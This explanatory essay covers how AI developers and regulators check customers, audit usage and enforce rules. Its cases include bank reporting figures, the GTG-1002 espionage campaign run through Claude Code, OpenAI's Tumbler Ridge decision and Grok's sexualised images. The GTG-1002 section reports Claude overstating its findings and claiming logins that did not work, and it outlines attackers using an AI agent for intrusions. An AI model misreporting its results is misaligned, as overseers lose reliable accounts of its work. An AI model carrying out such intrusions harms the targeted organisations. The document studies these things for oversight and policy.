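A US subpoena may achieve little against a gang abroad, but a developer can reject an applicant or close an account without going to court, so access checks can prevent some harm even if nobody is arrested. The burden on small firms is harder to address. A mandate could exempt small developers, but small customers would still have to complete the paperwork without a compliance department.

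### Checking the banking figures

Cato bases its objection to the fourth premise on the Bank Secrecy Act. Under this 1970 law and its later amendments, US financial institutions must verify customers' identities and report both suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Cato says that in a single year these requirements cost $59bn and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

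The figures come from Cato's Nicholas Anthony, whose *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) takes the number of reports from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. That number is sound, since the five kinds of report in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) add up to about 28.7 million. Three-quarters are cash reports, which institutions must file whether or not anything looks wrong. Another 1.8 million are reports of foreign accounts, filed by the account holders themselves.

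The $59bn cost is less certain. Anthony cites a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks. The study covers compliance with financial-crime rules in general, so the figure may include work that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require. It also predates the reports by about two years.

The 275 investigations are an estimate. The data series Anthony used didn't include the IRS's total for the year, so he averaged earlier years and got 2,631. FinCEN says that 11.7% of IRS investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Multiplying the three numbers gives 275, so Anthony seems to have left out cases that began with other kinds of filing. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives the actual total as 2,792 investigations (1,412 non-tax and 1,380 tax), and 11.7% of that is about 327.

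Cato's figures give one investigation per 104,000 reports, and the corrected ones give one per 88,000. Either way, the ratio is roughly one per 100,000, but it varies enormously between kinds of report:

| Kind of report | Filed in fiscal 2025 | IRS investigations that began with one | Reports per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity | 4.8 million | About 292 | About 16,000 |
| Cash transaction | 21.5 million | About 30 | About 700,000 |
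| All kinds | 28.7 million | About 327 | About 88,000 |

Reports that banks filed because something looked suspicious were more than 40 times as likely to start an IRS investigation as reports triggered by a cash threshold. A rule that made AI developers report every customer doing cyber work would resemble the cash threshold. Cato also predicts that developers facing penalties would flag every borderline case. Banks have a reason to do the same, since FinCEN imposed more than $1.3bn in penalties during the year.

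### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio covers one agency, while 464 agencies can use FinCEN's search tool. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to these reports in fiscal 2025 and 2,795 were convicted. It doesn't say how many of the cases began with a report. Anthony points out that even if reports had prompted every arrest, there would be only about one arrest per 5,000 reports.

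It also leaves out reports that helped in a case already under way. IRS investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6% of the investigations they opened had a filing on the main subject. These percentages show that investigators use the reports, but not that the reports affected the outcome, since many people who handle large amounts of cash have a filing whether or not they commit a crime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had earlier surveyed staff at six federal agencies for *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*. Over 72% of them had used the reports between 2015 and 2018 to find new subjects or expand existing investigations.

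Anthony replies that if the reports mostly help after police have a suspect, police could get a warrant for the records instead. This is a good argument against automatic reporting, but a warrant is of little use if the bank has no useful records, for example because the account is under a false name. Investigators can already use a more targeted method, in which FinCEN asks thousands of institutions whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests and got 64,259 positive responses. Developers could do something similar by verifying customers and keeping the records until investigators made a lawful request. The figures against mass reporting are not evidence against this approach.

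Many of the cash reports seem unnecessary. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. If the $10,000 threshold had risen with inflation since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. Raising the threshold might lose some useful reports, though. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows that 46% of the agency's new investigations had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000.

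Deterrence is harder to measure, because a money launderer who never opens an account leaves no report. In a survey of about 1,400 users that FinCEN cites, 91% of those who query the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But they were rating a tool they use themselves, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the results. Structuring is indirect evidence that the reports worry criminals, who would otherwise have little reason to split their deposits. However, criminals who adapt to the rule this way may commit just as much crime as before.

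The $59bn also excludes the harm to customers whom banks drop because they are expensive to monitor, as Anthony (2026) notes in testimony to Congress, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*. Some banks have left towns near the Mexican border, where cross-border payments are common. An AI developer with a similar duty might turn away small security firms to avoid the expense of monitoring them. Verifying customers accounted for an average of 29% of compliance costs at 11 banks that GAO studied, slightly more than reporting did.

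Nobody can yet weigh these costs against the benefits. A 2020 law required official statistics on how often the reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions, and Anthony says those statistics are five years overdue. The ABA Banking Journal quotes GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect such data, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports were useful. In Leveson's terms, the banking system has rules and heavy consequences but poor feedback. Any mandate for AI should require feedback from the start, including data on how many applicants developers rejected and how many approved customers later misused a model.

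### Customer screening at gene-synthesis firms

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem to AI developers, because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same material. Most leading companies compare orders with lists of controlled pathogens and have staff review near matches, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The US Screening Framework also recommends verifying that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

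This wording uses membership, which a university can confirm, as a stand-in for purpose. It would exclude most impostors but not a university employee with bad intentions. Screening the order as well provides some protection against that employee. Wybitul's proposal similarly combines a check on the user with a classification of the answer.

Banks and gene-synthesis firms differ mainly in who makes them check their customers. The law requires banks to verify their customers, arrange independent audits of their compliance programmes and submit to examination by federal regulators. The screening framework for gene synthesis only recommends customer checks and leaves companies to carry them out. A company that checks therefore bears a cost that competitors can avoid by not checking, and it may also lose impatient customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the gene-synthesis firms, since they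 mostly write and apply their own rules. This makes bad rules easier to correct, but outsiders have little way to tell whether the companies apply good ones.

### Stored identities and anonymous use

Identity checks create records that someone can steal, misuse or demand. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, collects and holds users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems but can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on the data and shares it with others only when the law requires. A break-in at Persona could expose the images, though one at Anthropic might not.

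Anthropic's age check stores much less. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that another provider, Yoti, deletes the user's documents and selfie as soon as it has checked their age, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A developer could verify identity the same way, but it would not have the records that Wybitul wants for investigations. If an approved customer later attacked a hospital, the developer could close the account but might not know whose it was. Keeping the documents makes more sense for a tool that writes attack code than for an ordinary chatbot.

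Records of what customers ask may be more sensitive than their passports. Cato describes a developer's logs as a searchable map of which firms are probing which systems and where those systems are weak. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep covered records for five years, and regulators might want a similar period for AI. If an attacker stole logs that old, owners would already have fixed many of the flaws they revealed, but probably not all. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping logs for less time and storing names separately from prompts.

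Even without a theft, people may stop asking questions if their names are attached. Cato mentions security researchers, academics and journalists, who often ask how an attack works to explain it or defend against it. Anthony, who co-founded a small human-rights group, says US disclosure rules can put the home addresses of such groups' officers on public record, where authoritarian governments can find them. An activist in that position has good reason not to give a passport to a chatbot company. Limiting checks to the riskiest capabilities would let most people use AI without showing ID, but the companies haven't promised to do this. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, and makes no exceptions.

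## Usage auditing: an espionage campaign and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An identity check shows who a customer is, but not what they later do with the model. Developers find that out through usage auditing, which means reviewing records of how people use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be much easier than judging one request at a time. Two cases show how it has worked. In 2025, Anthropic found hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and closed their accounts after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The same year, OpenAI banned a user who had written about gun violence, but the company did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

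### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company audits ChatGPT. The process has roughly five steps, each dealing with fewer cases than the one before:

1. Software looks for signs of misuse. Some of it sorts text into categories, and some compares files with known illegal images.
2. The company considers the account's other activity, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern.
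3. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, act on it or send it for closer review.
4. If the user has broken the rules, the company can issue a warning or a ban. OpenAI says it also tries to find and close a banned user's other accounts. Users can appeal.
5. If a case suggests serious harm in the real world, investigators assess it against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

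A novelist and a person planning an attack might both describe a shooting. Software can detect the subject, but a reviewer may need to see earlier chapters to recognise a novel. The steps after detection therefore depend on stored data.

| Step | Data needed | What happens if the developer keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flagging | The prompt and the answer | Software can check messages as they pass, but cannot recheck them when a better detector is available |
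| Grouping by account | An account identifier and a history of flags | Twenty related requests look like twenty separate ones |
| Human review | The flagged conversation and its context | The reviewer has a category label and no way to check it |
| Warning or ban | Past violations, and details that link accounts | Staff cannot check an appeal or recognise a user who comes back |
| Report to the authorities | The text, and the user's name or location | Police receive an allegation without evidence |

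Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their prompts. A hospital has good reason to want this, since stored prompts could be stolen. But the developer then has little to examine if it later suspects misuse. Keeping only flagged conversations is a compromise, but it discards any misuse the software missed. Anthropic discovered its January test breach in August because it still had the transcripts.

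### Studying use without reading conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's method, also called Clio, for finding patterns of use without having staff read individual conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each. The system discards clusters that represent too few people and arranges the rest into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. An analyst might learn that many users want help with marketing emails without seeing any of the emails.

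Clio is useful for finding misuse that is visible only across many accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the similarity between the prompts revealed the network. Clio also showed that the ordinary detectors had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

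The privacy protection also limits what Clio can find. A lone user who writes about killing people would probably end up in a large cluster about fiction, or in a small one that the system discards. Clio can show staff where to look, but enforcement requires data about individuals. To close the spammers' accounts, somebody had to trace the pattern back to particular customers.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

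Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its accounts in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the operation and closed accounts as it identified them. The company disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

The group had about 30 targets, including technology and financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for most stages of the work, from finding weaknesses to copying data out. A few of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic closed the accounts. In *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, Piscitello quotes Anthropic's claim that the agents gained access to "confirmed high-value targets", including major technology companies.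 Anthropic did not name the victims publicly.

Auditing therefore cut the campaign short but did not prevent it. It also let Anthropic warn organisations that might not have known about the intrusions. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers to detect similar activity. The group could still have switched to another developer's model or an open-weight one.

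Outside researchers doubted parts of the report. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) repeats the figure that attracted most attention, that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion work. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used, so defenders could not check the account or search their own systems for the same traces. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

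Some of these doubts are justified. The 90% figure depends on how Anthropic counted the work, and the attribution to China rests on evidence that outsiders haven't seen. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. This gives little reason to doubt that Anthropic found and closed the accounts, which is what matters for judging usage auditing. But a company that sells both the model and tools for defence benefits from a dramatic story, so it should publish enough evidence for others to check its claims.

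It is harder to tell how much misuse goes undetected. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the about 20 months to October 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels like GTG-1002. Such counts can rise because detection improves or because misuse becomes more common. Developers could measure detection more directly by having testers imitate known campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts, then recording how many of the imitations they catch and how quickly.

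### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

Anthropic could see the espionage in its records because the attackers were using Claude to carry it out. The Tumbler Ridge case was harder because OpenAI had to judge what a user might do elsewhere from her words alone.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system flagged the user's ChatGPT account for human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

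The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* notes that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral to the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said another reason for caution was that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns.

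On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and a sibling at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local secondary school, and died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, citing the Canadian Press, reports that company representatives met British Columbia officials on 11 February, at a meeting arranged before the shooting, and did not mention the account. The next day, they asked to be put in touch with the RCMP.

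The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary says OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public. The company's system for recognising banned users who return had failed to identify her. A ban can also reduce what a developer knows. If it works, the developer sees nothing further from someone who may still be dangerous. If the user returns unnoticed, the new account lacks the history that would alarm a reviewer.

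The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. The guns were later returned. Officers who saw the conversations alongside that history might have judged the danger differently from OpenAI's reviewers. They might also have visited again eight months before the attack and found no grounds to act.

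OpenAI has refused to show the conversations to provincial officials, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied the threshold or the threshold was too high. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria, which suggests that the threshold was too high.

### Changes in policy, law and the courts

OpenAI previously gave weight to signs of a specific plan. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, a user can be considered an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

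O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in use before the attack, a review of old bans could have brought the June account back to someone's attention. Solomon asked for such a review on 5 March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI can do this only if it has kept the messages.

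OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots. Geist (2026) explains in *Everything All At Once* that the bill does not require companies to notify the police. They would have to publish the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide whether to do so, along with the number and circumstances of their notifications. After five years, a review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

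A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce these duties. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* says the commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Such guidance might give companies a common threshold well before the five-year review, though it would have less force than a statutory duty. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December, when the minister responsible said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Karadeglija's *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (2026).

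A separate Canadian bill would require electronic service providers to retain more metadata, such as records of who used a service and when. It would also make this metadata easier for the police to obtain. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) quotes Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia, who objects to a "filing cabinet" of data on millions of people suspected of no crime. Metadata could help link a banned user to a second account, but it would not show a reviewer what the user had written.

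British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to help prevent a repeat. The claim that one call could have prevented the shooting will be difficult to prove, given what the police already knew.

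Families have brought their own suits in California. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much smaller. The families' lawyers allege that the company kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Whatever OpenAI's motive, we can use simple arithmetic to check whether "thousands" is plausible.

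### Twelve thousand flags a week

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and its software flags one in 100,000 of them each week. Reviewers would receive 12,000 cases a week. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 3,000 hours, or full-time work for 75 people.

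How many of those cases are real threats depends on how common such threats are. Let *N* be the number of users, *T* the number who pose a real threat, *s* the share of those threats that the software flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged users who pose a real threat is

*sT* / (*sT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)).

Nobody knows *T*, so the table covers several values. It gives the number of false flags for each real threat caught, assuming the software catches 80% of real threats.

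| Real threats in a week | Wrongly flags 1 user in 1,000,000 | Wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | Wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |

With 100 real threats and the middle error rate, the software flags 80 of them along with about 12,000 other people. A reviewer who reads 150 flagged conversations a week would find one real threat each week on average. After several weeks of reading mostly novels, jokes and angry outbursts, the reviewer could easily dismiss a real threat as well.

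The company can make the software stricter about what it flags, but it will then usually miss more threats. Suppose a stricter setting reduces false flags from 12,000 to 1,200 but catches only 40 of the 100 threats. Reviewers now read only 30 false cases for each real one, but they never see the other 60 dangerous users.

Human review greatly reduces the number of reports the police receive. Suppose reviewers refer 90% of the 80 real threats and 1% of the 12,000 false ones. The police then get 192 reports a week, and 72 of them (38%) are real. If reviewers refer 5% of the false ones instead, the total rises to 672 and only 11% are real. If there were only 10 real threats to begin with and reviewers referred 1% of the false ones, the police would get 127 reports, of which about seven would be real.

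So reporting could mean thousands of cases, since 192 a week is about 10,000 a year, but they would be spread over many countries. If 2% of the users were in Canada, the Canadian police would receive about four reports a week, or about 240 a week without human review.

These numbers are invented, apart from the size of ChatGPT, and the division into real and false threats is too simple, because someone who writes about violence may form a plan months later or never. The calculation still shows that a small error in reviewing can matter as much to the police as a large improvement in the software.

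### Whether to require reports

Eby wants a law that sets a threshold for reporting. paNOW quotes him arguing that a clear threshold would protect Canadians and also shield companies from privacy complaints, since they would be "just following the law". It would also stop a company from quietly raising its own threshold when reviewers are overloaded.

A better argument for a duty is that the police can combine a report with what they already know. Suppose one flagged user in 151 is a real threat, as in the middle of the table, and a history of police removing guns from the home is 50 times as common among the real threats as among the others. For a flagged user with that history, the chance of being a real threat rises from 1 in 151 to about 1 in 4. OpenAI did not have the police records and the police did not know about the account, so neither could have made this calculation. Tracy Vaillancourt,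 who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, told The Straits Times that the failure to refer the account was "a missed opportunity".

Developers already report another kind of harm on a large scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* says the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports, about 4,900 a week, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI, NCMEC reviews the reports before passing them to law enforcement. A similar body could screen threats of violence and spare local police some of the work. However, threats are harder to screen because a violent conversation may be fiction, and no reference collection could show whether it is. An image of child abuse is illegal in itself, and software can often match it to a known image.

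The main objection is that compulsory reporting would expose many innocent people to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold could lead to investigations of people who have done nothing wrong, and that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. The technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo told The Straits Times that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People who have violent thoughts and want help may also stop describing them to a chatbot if they expect a police visit, and the chatbot then could not direct them to a crisis service.

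Penalties could make companies report too much, as they can with banks. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and large fines already give companies a strong incentive to monitor and disclose more. This argument applies more strongly to a future duty to report than to the current bill, which leaves notification up to the company.

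A duty to report only known threats could also have the opposite effect, because a company could reduce its obligations by looking for fewer threats or deleting its records sooner. Drug companies had a similar reason to avoid studies that might reveal side effects. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* appears to read the bill as imposing no general duty to search for harmful content. Adding such a duty would close this gap, but it would also legally require companies to scan private conversations. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

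Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. That is a sensible first step, because nobody outside the companies can replace the invented numbers above with real ones. But publication alone would not have required anyone to act on the June account, and five years is a long time to wait for a review.

A narrow duty to report threats to the police seems defensible in the meantime. It would apply only after trained staff had read the conversation and found a credible risk of death or serious injury, so companies would not have to report every automated flag. Closing the account would no longer be enough once staff had found such a risk, but companies would not be penalised for an honest misjudgement. The police would also need to tell companies which reports proved useful, feedback that banks largely lack.

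## Platform rules: sexualised images made with Grok

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker under its usage policy. A company also needs a product and staff that enforce such a policy. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. Grok's developer, xAI, which Elon Musk controls along with X, already had a rule against the worst of these pictures.

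### From a written rule to a suspended account

Suppose a photo-editing service forbids sexualised pictures of people who haven't agreed to them. The written rule sets the limit and gives the company grounds to act, but it can't block a request. The company can set the product to refuse to undress a person in a photograph, or it can offer this as a menu option. Software can also check each picture before the user receives it. If a forbidden picture still gets out, staff can remove it and suspend the user's account.

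The later stages depend heavily on the settings, because weak settings always leave them more work. In an invented example, users make 10,000 forbidden requests. If the settings block 95% of them and the software catches 80% of the rest, 100 pictures get out. Without the settings, the same software lets 2,000 through. Removal and suspension may also come after other people have seen the picture and saved copies.

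### What the rules covered

xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X also says that it removes illegal content and suspends offending accounts.

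These rules covered only part of the problem. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini may be neither pornographic nor illegal, depending on the country and on what else it shows. X's warning also treated the user as the only offender. An uploaded picture comes from elsewhere, but Grok made these pictures and X published them.

### How many pictures

Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. About 6% of the generated images showed public figures. Bouchaud identified more than 350, roughly a third of them political.

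The study shows that Grok routinely produced pictures of scantily dressed people that week. It doesn't show how many of those people had consented, and it gives no total for the platform. The share of minors is the least certain figure, because Google's Gemini model estimated ages from appearance and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. If Gemini misclassified 1% of adults as teenagers, those errors would account for about half of the 2%.

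Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The words "at least" make the estimate sound like a count of confirmed cases. Even if the true number were a fifth of that, it would still be more than 4,000 images.

### X's restrictions in January

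An early change removed Grok's media tab, according to a headline in Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. This made the pictures harder to browse but did not stop Grok from making more.

X then limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Fewer people could make the pictures, and payment records could help X or the police trace those who did. But Grok would still make the same pictures for subscribers, so X was in effect charging for a tool that people were using for abuse.

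A third change was meant to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, noted that X said it had introduced measures to do this. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

Reuters then tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images, even when told that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X's announcement covered the Grok account on X, so other versions of Grok may have had different limits. Still, lack of context can't explain the failure, because the reporters gave Grok information about consent that a model normally lacks.

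### Eleven months of investigation

| Date (2026) | What X changed | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Removed the media tab and limited image tools to subscribers | Ofcom demanded an explanation, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | Announced measures against intimate images | Ofcom kept its investigation open |
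| 3 February | | Ofcom set out the limits of its powers over chatbots |
| 17 February | | Ofcom announced its own tests of X and Grok |
| 14 October | Had by now fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography | Ofcom narrowed its investigation |
| 2 December | | An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery began to apply |

Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January and opened its investigation on 12 January. Ofcom examines whether the company took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK, including whether it updated its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service. It doesn't decide whether individual posts should come down. If Grok's image editing counts as a significant change and X didn't assess it first, X would have broken the law even before anyone used it to make an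 image.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to stop doing business with the site, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom hasn't used any of these powers against X in this case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional notice, which X could contest before any final decision. To make faster progress on illegal content, Ofcom had dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography, at least for now, without making findings on them. It hoped to publish another update by the end of the year.

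The legislation also has gaps. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. A picture that Grok posts on X is therefore covered, but a similar picture another chatbot makes in a private conversation might not be.

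In January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In early December it still had not reached a decision. Vergnolle notes that the US administration has been pressing European regulators to enforce the act less.

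CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* mentions two other inquiries, one by California's attorney general, who took up the case soon after Ofcom did, and one by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

X made three changes in about two weeks, while neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision after most of a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the regulators, because a regulator that plans to impose a huge fine needs evidence that will survive an appeal, whereas a company can change its own product without proving anything. Investigations can also have an effect before they end. CMS attributes X's January announcement to mounting pressure from regulators. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography in certain circumstances, and X fixed the problem immediately when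 Ofcom raised it.

A final decision still matters to other companies because a rival considering a similar feature knows that a scandal may force it to make changes within days, but does not yet know what the scandal would cost.

Ofcom's planned tests were a better check than reading X's policies. In February and March, its researchers were to see how X and Grok behaved, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

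### The EU's ban

The EU also changed its law. The Commission's original November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on intimate imagery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban to the scandal and a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament. The ban took effect on 2 December, before the Commission had decided whether X had broken the older law.

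European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the ban in its introductory recitals. It applies to two kinds of provider:

- those that supply a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material;
- those whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A person or business using an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

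The second category could include a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok. A usage policy would probably not be enough to comply. Safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The recitals suggest refusal training, output filters, abuse detection and a way to report abuse. This moves much of the legal responsibility from the user, where X's warning had put it, to the company that designs the product.

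However, the ban on non-consensual material covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so a provider could comply and still let users edit a photo of a woman to show her in a bikini without her consent. Many of the pictures in Bouchaud's "minimal attire" category may therefore be legal under the ban, although other laws could apply to them.

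National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

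Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudification sites on the morning the ban took effect and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports the same result from a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, but the two findings are probably not independent, because the researcher Benjamin Shultz has worked on the subject for both publishers. The one site that had disappeared was under Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

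One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' own checks were poor. They mainly asked users to tick a box confirming consent, while the regulation calls for a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating it. When Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, none rejected it because of its content and six produced a nude for free. The ban did not cover those nudes, because they showed no identifiable person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with real pictures that people have donated.

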